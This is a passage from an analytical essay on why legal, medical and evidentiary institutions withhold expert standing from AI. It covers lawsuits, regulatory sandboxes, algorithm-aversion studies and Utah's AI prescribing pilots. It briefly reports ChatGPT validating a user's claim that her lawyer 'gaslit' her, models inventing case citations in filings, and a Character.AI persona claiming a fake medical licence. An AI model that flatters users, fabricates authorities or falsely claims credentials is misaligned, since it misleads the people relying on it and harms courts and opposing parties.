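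Nippon Life's motive for suing OpenAI in March 2026 is less obvious. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim against the insurer, and her lawyer told her she couldn't reopen it. According to Kalish's account of the allegations, she gave ChatGPT his messages and asked whether he had "gaslit" her, and it agreed that he had. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to produce more than 60 filings, one of which cited an invented case. Nippon Life wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

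In May, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the claims, arguing that ChatGPT cannot practise law because it is a tool and not a person (summarised in Mealey's, *OpenAI*, 2026). Nippon Life replied that it was suing the company, and that the company is responsible for its tool. The case was still pending in October. Nippon Life did not rely on the 1917 law against corporations practising law, although Kalish considers it the obvious fit.

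Nippon Life was the opposing party and had to pay lawyers to answer the filings. Its case suggests that the ban might protect not only law firms that lose fees and clients who get bad advice, but also people whom a badly advised litigant drags back into court. The ban still does little for someone like Dela Torre, because she broke no licensing rule by filing the papers herself.

Pennsylvania brought a similar case about medicine. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice* (2026) reports that the state wants a court to stop Character.AI's chatbots from posing as doctors. According to the law firm Dechert, a character called Emilie allegedly offered psychiatric assessments, said she had a Pennsylvania licence and gave a false licence number. A ban on faking credentials is easy to justify on either reading, and even a very accurate chatbot should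 not break it.

### Utah, Arizona and Garfield.Law

Some regulators have loosened their rules. In 2020 Utah's supreme court opened a "sandbox", a supervised trial in which businesses can offer legal services in ways the ordinary rules forbid. Non-lawyers may own these businesses, and software may give some of the advice. The businesses report complaints to the regulator, which in the early years counted fewer than one complaint of harm per thousand services. Arizona has let non-lawyers own state-licensed law firms since 2021, and in February 2025 it licensed one owned by the accounting company KPMG.

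Stanford researchers who studied both reforms in 2022 found that most of the new businesses still used lawyers to deliver their services, so the low rate of complaints is weak evidence about software that advises people on its own. The reforms also fit poorly with the territorial view, because the judges who opened these markets were lawyers. The view fits other states better. California's legislature barred the State Bar in 2022 from spending money on a similar trial, after lawyers' groups objected.

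England has gone further with AI. In May 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law, a firm that uses AI to recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court. The system can write a first reminder for £2, then a formal demand, and then the claim papers. The client must approve each step. The system may not propose case law, because the regulator saw a high risk of invented material. Named solicitors remain accountable for everything the firm produces, and the firm carries insurance like any other law firm.

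Garfield.Law shows that a legal regulator will accept a very cheap AI service if people are accountable for it, which supports the view that the profession's rules protect clients. But lawyers weren't earning much from these debts, since their fees could easily exceed the sum in dispute, and the regulator operates separately from the Law Society, which represents solicitors' interests. The territorial view would also predict that a regulator with less to gain from refusal would be more willing to approve, so the case is weaker evidence for client protection.

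England also reserves much less work for lawyers. Conducting litigation requires authorisation, but anyone, including a software company, may give legal advice for a fee. Protecting clients therefore doesn't seem to require a definition as broad as the one in Illinois, unless English clients are suffering harm that nobody has noticed. In this case, the standing still belongs to the firm and its solicitors, and the regulator gave the program no title.

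### Machine output as expert evidence

Courts also decide whom to treat as an expert, and they don't require a witness to have a licence. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, a person can qualify through knowledge, skill, experience, training or education, so a mechanic with no certificates may testify about brakes. The judge decides in each case whether the testimony is reliable enough for a jury to hear.

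Andrea Roth (2017) argued in *Machine Testimony* that courts treat many machines as objects even though their outputs are claims that a jury has to believe or reject. A human witness may lie, speak ambiguously, forget, or misperceive what happened. Courts guard against this with oaths, cross-examination and the rule against hearsay, which excludes many out-of-court statements but applies only to statements by people. Roth pointed out that a program can mislead in similar ways, because its designers may build in a bias, its output may be ambiguous, or it may analyse the data wrongly. In one New York murder case, two programs analysed the same DNA mixture, and only one linked the defendant to it.

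An oath would be pointless for a program, so Roth proposed other safeguards, which provide a kind of answerability that doesn't depend on punishment. The opposing party could examine the program before trial, see records of its past errors, and run it again with different assumptions.

Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 would adopt part of this approach. It would apply when a party offers machine output without an expert witness, if Rule 702 would have governed the same claim from a human. Law360's example is a program's analysis of whether two works in a copyright case are substantially similar. The judge could admit the output only if it would help the jury, rested on sufficient data, and came from reliable methods reliably applied to the facts. The rule would exempt the output of simple scientific instruments.

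As of late 2026 the rule is not in force and may never be. The public could comment from August 2025 to February 2026, and the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) received more than 70 written comments and heard testimony at two hearings. In June 2026 the committee above it declined to recommend action and sent the rule back for further study, according to a timeline by the law firm Proskauer. LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* describes a symposium planned for October on whether the courts need such a rule. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reports that officials are "inching toward mothballing" the project.

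The American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, thought the proposed Rule 707 was too broad. A witness at one hearing objected to translating "the vocabulary of human expert witnesses" into a standard for machines and wanted the committee to write a separate one. The territorial view explains little of this. The rule would let a party use a reliable program without paying an expert, so expert witnesses are the ones who could lose fees, and they don't write the rules of evidence. Under the draft, judges would assess how good the output is, not whether its source is licensed, so courts have come closer than bar authorities to judging machines on performance.

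### Invented citations

Lawyers who want restrictions on AI can point to the well-documented problem that language models sometimes invent court decisions, which people then cite in filings without checking. In the first prominent American case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the judge imposed a $5,000 penalty. Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at about 712 at the end of December 2025, and it had reached 2,184 by October 10, 2026.

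Vaquill AI (2026), a legal data company, counted 1,492 American entries in the October version. Of these, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. The entries involving lawyers rose from 4 in 2023 to 14 in 2024, 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. About a fifth of all entries involving lawyers recorded a professional sanction. In the 158 with a financial penalty or fee award, the median was $3,000. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) had recorded 100 suspected and confirmed cases by late October.

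Some courts have been much harsher. The largest American award in the database, $110,204, came from an Oregon dispute over a family winery. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs' briefs contained 15 invented cases and eight invented quotations, and that the lawyers offered no explanation. In June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended lawyers from practising before it for six months. A lawyer in an Alabama case had to pay more than $55,000, and the judge recommended that the state bar find the lawyer incompetent, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*.

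These cases are good evidence that unchecked AI can harm clients and waste courts' time. They don't show how often this happens, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without trouble. The number is probably large, since Kalish cites two studies that found signs of AI writing in over 18% of filings by people without lawyers.

The cases also give little support for keeping AI away from the public while letting lawyers use it. All 587 entries for lawyers involve people who had, or were supposed to have, the training that a licence certifies. Their licences didn't stop them from filing made-up material, though courts could suspend those licences. For people without lawyers, the alternative to AI is often no help at all. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, estimated in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or not enough for 92% of their serious civil legal problems.

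### Where lawyers resist and where they don't

Lawyers' resistance to software has not been strongest where the most money is at stake, as it should be if they were simply protecting their fees. Large lawsuits used to require teams of lawyers to read huge numbers of documents at hourly rates. In 2012 a federal judge approved the use of software to find the relevant ones. The profession largely accepted this, yet DoNotPay drew threats over a traffic ticket, where far less money was at stake.

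Abbott's idea of subordination fits the evidence better. Lawyers use document software and still sell the result, while DoNotPay offered customers a way to do without lawyers. Recent guidance from bar associations fits the same pattern. The New York State Bar Association's *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explain how lawyers should use AI competently and check its work. In Florida, a proposed opinion would let lawyers use AI agents, which can carry out tasks with little supervision, but not for taking depositions or negotiating claims. *Florida Bar takes aim at agentic AI in new proposed guidelines* (Robert, 2026) reports that a bar committee will vote on the proposal in the second week of December. Questioning witnesses and negotiating are well paid, but mistakes in them can also be hard to undo, so the restriction could protect lawyers' territory,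 their clients, or both.

The New York bar has also told lawyers not to bill clients for the time that AI saves them, according to Law360's *NY State Bar Says Attys Can't Bill Time Saved By AI*. A group concerned only with its members' incomes would be unlikely to volunteer this guidance. Lawyers give up little by following it, however, because billing for hours nobody worked was already improper, and a firm can raise its rates or charge a fixed fee.

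A dispute in New York is harder to explain by fees. Upsolve, a nonprofit, wanted to train volunteers who weren't lawyers to give free legal advice to people facing debt lawsuits, few of whom would have hired a lawyer. New York's ban on practicing law without a license covered the volunteers, and the state defended it in court. Officials may have feared bad advice, or they may have been protecting the profession's control over who gives legal advice, which can matter to lawyers even when no fee depends on it.

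The usual American ban has no exception for services that prove they are accurate, though a ban meant to protect clients should have one. Injured clients made very few of the complaints in Rhode's survey, though they should make most of them if the ban is there to protect them. Places with narrower bans should also have more harm, but England, which has a narrower ban, doesn't obviously have more. Protecting lawyers' territory therefore better explains how much work the ban covers. But even the reformers in England insisted on a named solicitor and insurance, which client protection explains better because neither requirement did much to protect other solicitors' fees.

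A self-interested motive wouldn't make a restriction wrong. Doctors profited when bad medical schools closed, but patients benefited too. To test whether clients need the ban, independent lawyers could review a random sample of advice from AI services and from human lawyers on the same kinds of problem. If the AI advice proved at least as good, and the companies carried insurance, lawyers who still opposed the services would need a reason other than protecting clients.

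## The view that people distrust machine judgment

Many people prefer a human expert without having any fees to protect. A patient may want a doctor to read her scan even after learning that a program makes fewer mistakes. Psychologists call it algorithm aversion when people prefer human judgment to a machine's even though the machine is more accurate. If this is common among the people who run institutions or those they serve, it could explain why machines with excellent results have so little standing. Publishing better results might not help much, because these people object to something other than accuracy.

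The evidence for this view is older than modern AI. In the earliest cases, psychologists ignored formulas simple enough to work out by hand.

### Meehl's comparison of clinicians with formulas

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared predictions that clinicians made by thinking over the facts about a person with predictions made by putting such facts into a fixed formula. In one study from 1943, a formula predicted college students' first-year grades from two numbers, an aptitude test score and a high-school record. The counsellors who predicted the same grades had both numbers, several other test results, an eight-page form about each student's home and hobbies, and an interview. They predicted women's grades about as well as the formula did, and men's grades less well.

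Meehl found about 20 such studies. The formula did at least as well as the clinicians in all of them once one statistical error was corrected, according to Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (1996).

When Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed the subject in *Science* in 1989, there were nearly 100 studies, and the result was much the same. In one of them, 29 clinicians used a personality test to judge whether patients were psychotic or neurotic. They were right 62% of the time on average, and the best of them was right 67% of the time. A formula that only added and subtracted a few of the test's scores was right 70% of the time.

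*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies of health and human behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate than clinicians on average. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the clinicians were clearly more accurate in eight (about 6%), and the two were roughly equal in the other 64. A difference counted as clear if it was at least as large as the one between 50% and 60% accuracy. The clinicians had more information than the formula in most of the studies and never had less. The eight exceptions had nothing obvious in common, so they don't point to a specialty in which clinicians are better.

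Formulas do well partly because they are consistent. Lewis Goldberg (1970) wrote an equation to imitate each of 29 clinicians, and every equation diagnosed patients more accurately than the clinician it imitated. The clinicians had reasonable ideas about which scores mattered but applied them differently from one patient to the next.

These studies tested only the step of turning facts into a prediction. Clinicians had often gathered the facts, and some of the formulas used clinicians' own ratings, so the research doesn't show that a formula could replace a clinician. In these studies, clinicians could usually have left the prediction to a formula without losing accuracy, but Grove and Meehl thought that only a minority of practitioners accepted this.

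### The clinicians' objections

Grove and Meehl answered 17 objections to formulas. These are some of the main ones:

| Objection | Reply |
|---|---|
| We use both methods. | If the formula says to admit an applicant and the committee says to reject him, the dean can follow only one of them. |
| Statistics describe groups, and my patient is unique. | Anyone facing surgery would want to know how many patients die of it. |
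| The studies don't apply to me. | Very few clinicians beat the formula, and nobody can claim to be one of them without keeping a record. |
| Formulas treat people as objects. | Caring about a patient means making the decision most likely to help, and a doctor can still be warm when explaining it. |
| We want to understand people, not predict what they'll do. | Patients and taxpayers are paying for a good decision. |
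| Clinicians would win if they got feedback on their mistakes. | Feedback mostly helps the weaker clinicians, and statisticians could use it to improve the formula too. |

One objection to relying on a formula is that it leaves out rare facts. Meehl imagined a formula that gives a professor an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday. But the professor has just broken his leg and is in a hip cast, so anyone who knows this should overrule the formula. Clinicians often feel they know a fact like this about a patient.

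Grove and Meehl's reply is a matter of arithmetic. Suppose the prediction is a simple yes or no. Let d be the share of cases in which the clinician and the formula disagree, and q the share of those disagreements in which the clinician is right. Then the clinician's accuracy minus the formula's is

d × (2q − 1)

If a clinician and a model disagree about 20% of patients and the clinician is right in 40% of those cases, the clinician is 4 percentage points less accurate than the model. Clinicians can be more accurate than the model only if they are right in more than half of the disagreements, and the studies show that they are rarely more accurate.

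But Grove and Meehl conceded that not every disagreement involves a supposed broken leg. Many arise because the clinician is inconsistent, and these could hide a smaller number of justified overrulings. A clinician who overruled the formula only for very clear facts might beat it, but in 1996 they knew of no study that had tested this. This possibility is still a reasonable argument for sign-off by a human who seldom intervenes.

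Grove and Meehl suggested six causes of clinicians' resistance, including fear of losing work, pride, and a general dislike of computers that outdo people. They thought poor scientific training was probably the most important, since many clinicians had never heard of the research. Someone who hasn't heard of a formula can't be averse to it, and fear of losing work is part of a different view, that professions protect their territory. The history shows that clinicians did not use better formulas, but it is weaker evidence that they distrusted them.

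### Losing confidence after seeing a mistake

Experiments can isolate distrust better, because the participants have no profession to defend. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to play an admissions officer and forecast how well real business students had done. A statistical model made forecasts from the same applications. One group first saw 15 of the model's forecasts and how each turned out. A second group made 15 forecasts themselves and saw the results, a third did both, and a control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus.

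Participants would have earned $1.78 on average by using the model's forecasts and $1.38 by using their own. But those who had seen the model perform were much less likely to choose it than those who hadn't, even if they had seen it outperform them. On a five-point scale, confidence in the model averaged 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had seen only the model's results. Participants made larger errors than the model did, but seeing those errors didn't significantly reduce their confidence in themselves.

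Goldman thinks a track record may be the best evidence a layperson can have about an expert. In this experiment, seeing the model's track record made participants less willing to use it, although it was better than their own. The model was still off by about 22 percentile points on average, so people may reasonably have been disappointed. But in a later experiment on airline traffic, seeing the model perform had the same effect, even though it made only about half as much error as the participants. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that people would probably be willing to use a nearly perfect model.

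*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), by the same researchers, tested whether people would be more willing to use a model if they could adjust its forecasts. The researchers told 288 people that a model's forecasts of school pupils' test results were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Only 32% chose to use the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, but 76% chose it when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. In a larger online experiment, people seemed to want some control but to care little how much. The model was chosen by 47% of those who could not adjust its forecasts, 71% of those who could adjust them by up to 10 or 5 percentiles, and 68% of those who could adjust them by up to 2.

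This may be part of the appeal of assistive AI, since a doctor who can change a program's answer may accept a program she would otherwise refuse. But requiring a doctor's approval also gives patients someone to hold responsible and keeps doctors employed, so we can't tell from the requirement's popularity which of these motives explain it.

### Patients who think a machine will miss what is particular to them

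Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge (2019), in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence*, studied people choosing their own care. In one experiment, they offered students a free stress assessment. About 40% signed up when a doctor would do it and 26% when a computer would, although the researchers described the two as equally accurate. In other experiments, people were willing to pay less for automated care.

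Longoni and colleagues attribute this resistance to "uniqueness neglect", a worry that a machine will overlook whatever makes one's own case unusual. This is the objection about unique patients that Meehl discussed, here raised by patients themselves. People who considered themselves more unique resisted more strongly. The resistance disappeared when participants were choosing for someone else, when the researchers presented the care as personalised, or when the AI only supported a doctor's decision.

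Three of the experiments also varied how accurate the doctor and the program were. Longoni and colleagues concluded that people resisted the program even when it was better. Pezzo and Beckstead (2020), in *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, disagreed, using the same data. Participants had rated their preference on a seven-point scale, with 4 meaning no preference and higher numbers favouring the program. The averages in the three experiments were between 4.64 and 5.25 when the program was slightly more accurate, and between 5.48 and 5.97 when it was much more accurate. People liked a better program less than a human who was better by the same margin, but they still preferred it to the worse doctor.

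In their 2020 reply, *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute in a compensatory decision*, Longoni and colleagues said they had meant that people resist AI when everything else is equal. On that reading, being a machine is a disadvantage that enough accuracy can outweigh. This claim is much too weak to support the psychological view, because it implies that patients should accept a program with clearly better results.

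*Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) offers a partial explanation for the disadvantage: people find algorithms hard to understand and wrongly believe they understand how doctors decide. *Overcoming Consumer Resistance to AI in General Health Care* (Gaczek, Pozharliev and colleagues, 2023) reports five studies of AI health assessments. People were less willing to follow the AI when it found nothing wrong, as the American Marketing Association's *Patients Trust AI More When the News Is Bad* explains. This would be a problem for Mitchell Katz's proposal on mammograms, under which women would get good news from the program alone, while a radiologist would check any bad news first.

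### Experiments that found the opposite

Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, showed 202 people a photograph and asked them to guess the person's weight. Everyone then received the same advice, 163 pounds, and could revise the guess. Half were told that it came from an algorithm, and half that it was the average guess of earlier participants. (The true weight was 164 pounds.) The researchers measured how far people moved towards the advice:

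weight on advice = (final guess − first guess) / (advice − first guess)

A value of 0 means someone ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. The average was 0.45 for advice from the algorithm and 0.30 for advice from people. Participants also gave the algorithm's advice more weight when they predicted the popularity of songs (0.37 against 0.21) and whether one stranger would be attracted to another (0.38 against 0.26). In another experiment, participants chose which advice to see, and 75% picked the algorithm's.

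Logg and colleagues also asked 119 researchers, recruited largely through the mailing list of a society for the study of judgment, to predict the result of the attraction experiment. On average, they expected people to give the human advice 14 points more weight than the algorithm's, but people gave it about 11 points less. These experts evidently believed in algorithm aversion more firmly than the evidence justified.

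The exception was national security professionals who regularly made forecasts. They gave the algorithm less weight than laypeople did and were less accurate as a result. They may not have distrusted machines in particular, since people who are confident in their own judgment may discount advice from anyone.

### Language models, with and without the label

To separate people's opinions of an answer from their opinions of its source, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, gave about 2,300 people identical medical advice and varied only the label. People who thought the advice came from AI, or from a doctor working with AI, found it less reliable and less empathetic, and were less willing to follow it, than people who thought it came from a doctor alone. The result for the doctor working with AI is hard to reconcile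 with Longoni's finding that a doctor's involvement removes resistance. The results may differ because Longoni's doctor clearly made the decision, while this label left unclear who did.

The same thing happens with emotional support. In nine experiments with 6,282 people, Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) found that participants rated replies as more empathic and supportive when they believed a human had written them.

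People often prefer the machine's answers when they aren't labeled. Shruthi Shekar and colleagues (2025) showed 300 people answers to medical questions, some by doctors on an online platform and some by a language model. Participants couldn't reliably tell them apart, and rated the model's accurate answers as more trustworthy and complete than the doctors'. They rated even its inaccurate answers about as highly as the doctors', and said they would follow that advice. PsyPost's *Startling study finds people overtrust AI-generated medical advice* cautions that doctors clearly trying to give their best answers might have done better.

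Eike Schneiders and colleagues (2025) found something similar with legal advice in three experiments with 288 people. Participants who didn't know the source were more willing to act on a language model's advice than on a lawyer's. Those who knew the source were about equally willing to act on either.

These results don't support the view that people generally distrust what machines produce. People rate an answer lower when they learn that a machine wrote it, but if they don't know, they may accept a wrong answer. A credential is supposed to help with this problem.

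### What could reconcile the findings

Much of the disagreement probably depends on which human the machine is compared with. Logg's participants compared an algorithm with people like themselves, while Longoni's compared one with a doctor. Someone who prefers a doctor to an unfamiliar program may just be trusting a medical licence, which is meant to show that the doctor is competent.

People often start out willing to use a machine but become less willing once they see it make mistakes. Logg's participants never saw the algorithm fail. Logg and colleagues point out that the control groups in Dietvorst's experiments, which hadn't seen the model's errors either, also chose the model more often than the human. The two sets of experiments therefore agree when their conditions are similar.

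Expertise seems to make people less willing to listen to an algorithm, the opposite of what an institution would want. The professionals in Logg's study relied on the algorithm least, and participants in Dietvorst's experiments were more likely to choose the model over a stranger's judgment than over their own. People may therefore be most reluctant to rely on a machine when it would replace their own judgment.

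Whether a task involves calculation or feeling explains less than one might expect, since Logg's participants preferred the algorithm even for questions of romantic attraction. Longoni's participants disliked having a machine judge them personally. The stakes may also matter, since a wrong diagnosis can kill and a wrong guess about a photograph loses the participant a small prize at most. But the medical experiments also had a doctor as the alternative, so it is hard to say how much of the difference was due to the stakes.

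### From individual attitudes to an institution's rule

A preference for doctors among patients better explains why a medical program has few customers than why a state refuses to license it. Patients who distrust the program can avoid it without the law's help. The refusal affects only people who would have used it, and the more widespread the distrust, the fewer of them there are. Public distrust could still lead to a ban if voters wanted to protect other people from machines.

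People may use AI often without trusting it. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that more than 40 million people a day asked ChatGPT about health, and many people without lawyers seem to write their court filings with AI. In a 2024 survey by KFF, an American health-research organisation, 17% of adults said they consulted chatbots about health at least once a month. Yet most adults, including 56% of those who used AI, weren't confident that the answers were accurate. People may ask a chatbot they doubt because it is free and available at any hour, while a doctor's appointment can be weeks away.

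Widespread use can also give a regulator a reason for caution unrelated to prejudice. Andrew Bean and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong. Language models working alone named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using those models did so less than 35% of the time, no better than people using their usual sources. The models dated from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for what a patient has left out. But a regulator who knew only the 95% figure would have greatly overestimated how well people did when using the models.

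The psychological view is more plausible as a claim about officials. Medical boards and courts are full of experienced professionals, the group that gave the algorithm least weight in Logg's study. They also see machines' mistakes more often than their successes. A judge hears about the brief with invented cases but has no reason to notice the many accurate briefs that AI helped to write. Dietvorst's participants lost confidence after seeing a fair sample of the model's work, so someone who sees mainly its failures would presumably lose more.

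Such officials may also have incomes to protect or worry about who will answer for mistakes, so their opposition alone isn't evidence of distrust. Researchers could test for distrust by showing members of a medical board the same clinical results and telling half of them that a program produced the results and half that a foreign-trained doctor did. Both descriptions would have to include the same supervision and insurance, or the board might be responding to a difference in who answers for mistakes.

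Distrust of machines does not explain some of the institutional record well. The US Chess Federation made Belle a master, and Medicare kept paying for computer-aided mammography long after a large study had found no benefit. Officials with a strong aversion to machines would be unlikely to do either. New York's ban on unlicensed legal practice also restricts people, and the state applied it to stop Upsolve's volunteers from giving free advice about debt.

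## The view that machines already hold authority without the title

All five explanations assume that institutions withhold standing from machines that perform well. A rival view holds that this is only half true, because institutions already let some machines make decisions that people act on every day. This is easy to miss because the machines have no titles. At Wimbledon, a camera system decides whether a serve is out, and players can't appeal, though the system lacks the title of official that a person making the same calls would have.

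### An eye test without an eye doctor

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina long before the patient notices anything. Doctors therefore recommend regular eye examinations, which many patients skip. IDx-DR, a program from the American company now called Digital Diagnostics, lets a family doctor's staff do the test during an ordinary visit. Someone with a few hours' training photographs each eye twice. If the program finds more than mild disease, it refers the patient to an eye specialist. Otherwise, it recommends another test in a year. In April 2018, IDx-DR became the first device the FDA authorised to give a screening result without a clinician interpreting the image.

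Michael Abràmoff, who founded the company, and colleagues (2018) tested the program on 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. They checked its results against a specialist reading centre's grades of more detailed photographs and scans of the same eyes, which is a tougher comparison than one eye doctor's opinion. Of the 819 people with complete results, 198 had more than mild disease, and the program found 173 of them (87%). It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621 (90%). Both rates exceeded the targets the researchers had set in advance, which were 85% and 82.5%.

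These results are good but hardly superhuman. About 27% of the program's referrals were false alarms, and about 4% of the people it cleared had the disease. The FDA still authorized it to do one task based on its score on that task, without requiring it to find glaucoma or comfort a frightened patient. The agency limited its use to adults aged 22 and over with no earlier diagnosis of diabetic eye disease.

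After IDx-DR received permission to act, it gained other parts of expert standing. In 2021 the AMA-convened panel that writes American billing codes introduced one for automated analysis of retinal images. Medicare later set a national price of around $45, so it pays for a program's report much as it pays for a doctor's. Digital Diagnostics, the company responsible for IDx-DR, accepts liability for the program's errors when doctors use it as directed, and carries malpractice insurance.

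The AI eye test for diabetes has had much less success in getting people to rely on it. Kevin Wu and colleagues (2023) searched a large database of American insurance claims and found about 15,000 for this kind of test up to mid-2023, when more than 29 million Americans had diagnosed diabetes. The database was incomplete and use has probably grown since, but the gap is very large. Reluctant patients don't seem to be the main reason. Risa Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either an AI eye test at their clinic or a referral to an eye doctor. Within six months, everyone in the first group had been tested, compared with 22% of the second. Before any patient can choose the AI test, a clinic has to buy the camera and find someone to operate it.

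### Normal X-rays and mammograms in Europe

In 2022 ChestLink, a program from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received the CE mark, which medical devices need to be sold in the European Union. ChestLink writes the final report on a chest X-ray when it rates the X-ray as very likely to be normal. Radiologists report on the rest.

Louis Plesner and colleagues (2023) ran the program on X-rays from 1,529 patients at Danish hospitals. It flagged 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal ones. It did this by being extremely cautious, and cleared only 120 of the 429 normal X-rays. A hospital using it this way would spare its radiologists from reading about 8% of their chest X-rays. The program can be safer than a radiologist at this task partly because it can leave an X-ray undecided, which a radiologist on duty usually can't do.

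Breast screening may be next. Blake (2026), in *Imaging AI Tools Now Triage 14 Conditions and File Reports*, reports that the German company Vara obtained a CE certificate in September 2026 for its software to report normal mammograms without a radiologist in 32 European countries. Germany's PRAIM study tested Vara's software, but only alongside radiologists. The certificate also doesn't change the rules of national screening programmes, such as Germany's long-standing requirement that two doctors read each mammogram.

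### Utah's prescribing pilots

Utah has begun to let AI take part in decisions about renewing prescriptions. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can sign agreements that suspend particular state rules for one company, initially for up to a year, and in October 2025 it signed one with Doctronic, which runs an AI health assistant. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes the pilot as the first state-approved programme in the country to let AI take part legally in such decisions.

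Doctronic's AI asks patients about side effects, allergies and other drugs. It then recommends renewing an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the case to a physician. It can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of the state's medical board signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They had learned of the agreement only after the system was live, and they argued that a renewal is a clinical decision because a patient may have developed side effects or need a different dose. The state refused the next day. Officials replied in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) that a physician was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, and pointed out that the board's role was advisory. The two sides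 have since formed a working group.

Nolla Health's pilot, which began on October 5, 2026, lets an AI start a treatment. Adults with mild or moderate acne scan their faces with an app and answer questions, and the AI chooses from eight creams and other topical drugs. The system must refuse or refer some patients, including anyone who is pregnant.

News reports have disagreed about how much doctors still do. In July, Constantin (2026) wrote in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* that Doctronic's AI was renewing prescriptions without a doctor. TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) had "without direct human oversight" in its headline about Nolla, but later said that doctors would review the first 100 prescriptions. The confusion probably arises because both agreements let the AI act before its decisions are reviewed, once it has passed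 an earlier stage. The table gives the stages as the state describes them, mostly in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

| | Doctronic (renewals) | Nolla (acne) |
|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | A physician approves every renewal in advance | Two physicians approve every prescription in advance |
| Stage 2 | The AI issues renewals and a clinician reviews them soon afterwards | The AI issues prescriptions and physicians review them weekly |
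| Stage 3 | Clinicians check a random sample | Physicians check at least 10% every month |
| Latest reported stage | Stage 1 (November 2026) | Stage 1 (October 2026) |

ASCO AI's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) gives a different schedule for Nolla, with daily reviews in the second stage and weekly ones in the third. Tanner's *States split on regulating AI in medicine* (2026) reported on November 4 that a licensed practitioner was still authorising every Doctronic request. Doctronic's original agreement ran only until October, so the state has presumably extended it.

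Leaving the first stage has also become harder for Doctronic. It originally had to complete 250 prescriptions, but now has to complete 250 in each group of drugs, and the state must still approve the move. A third company, Legion Health, renews psychiatric drugs and must reach more than 98% agreement with clinicians on its first 250 requests, according to TechRepublic's *Utah Lets an AI Chatbot Renew Some Psychiatric Prescriptions in New Pilot*.

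Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the first physician wanted more information, a second reviewed the case, and at least one of the two approved 97%. The last figure is generous because a second opinion could only move a case in the AI's favour. The physicians also worked for Doctronic, and the sample was small. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, gives a more useful comparison, reporting that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as with each other.

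For now, both pilots are assistive AI with sign-off, and they support the rival view less than the headlines suggest. Public Citizen's *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026) warns that human review will become occasional in the later stages. If that happens, it is unclear what the physician named on the prescription would answer for. The state assures patients in its published answers that the licensing standards for these physicians are unchanged. But under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all parties signed despite its title, the licensing division won't discipline a clinician who relies on the AI and whose only role in a renewal is as the named prescriber. The patient can still sue, and Doctronic must have insurance or the money to pay. So the state has kept compensation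 but given up some of its power to discipline, which defenders of licensing think is the part of answerability that a company can't replace.

Federal law may also be an obstacle. The law professor Sara Gerke told ASCO AI that a state can waive only its own rules, and asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs FDA permission. The same question would apply to Cicero's model act, which would make state permission for AI services last longer.

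### Machines that judge people

FIDE won't make a chess engine a grandmaster, but it uses engines to help decide whether a grandmaster has cheated. An engine gives each position a score in hundredths of a pawn, as Regan, in *Rating Computer Science Via Chess*, explains, and works out the score by searching through possible moves and replies. Regan also developed a statistical test that FIDE uses. It estimates how likely an honest player of a given rating would be to choose the engine's favourite move in each position, and compares the total with what the player did:

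z = (actual matches − expected matches) / standard deviation

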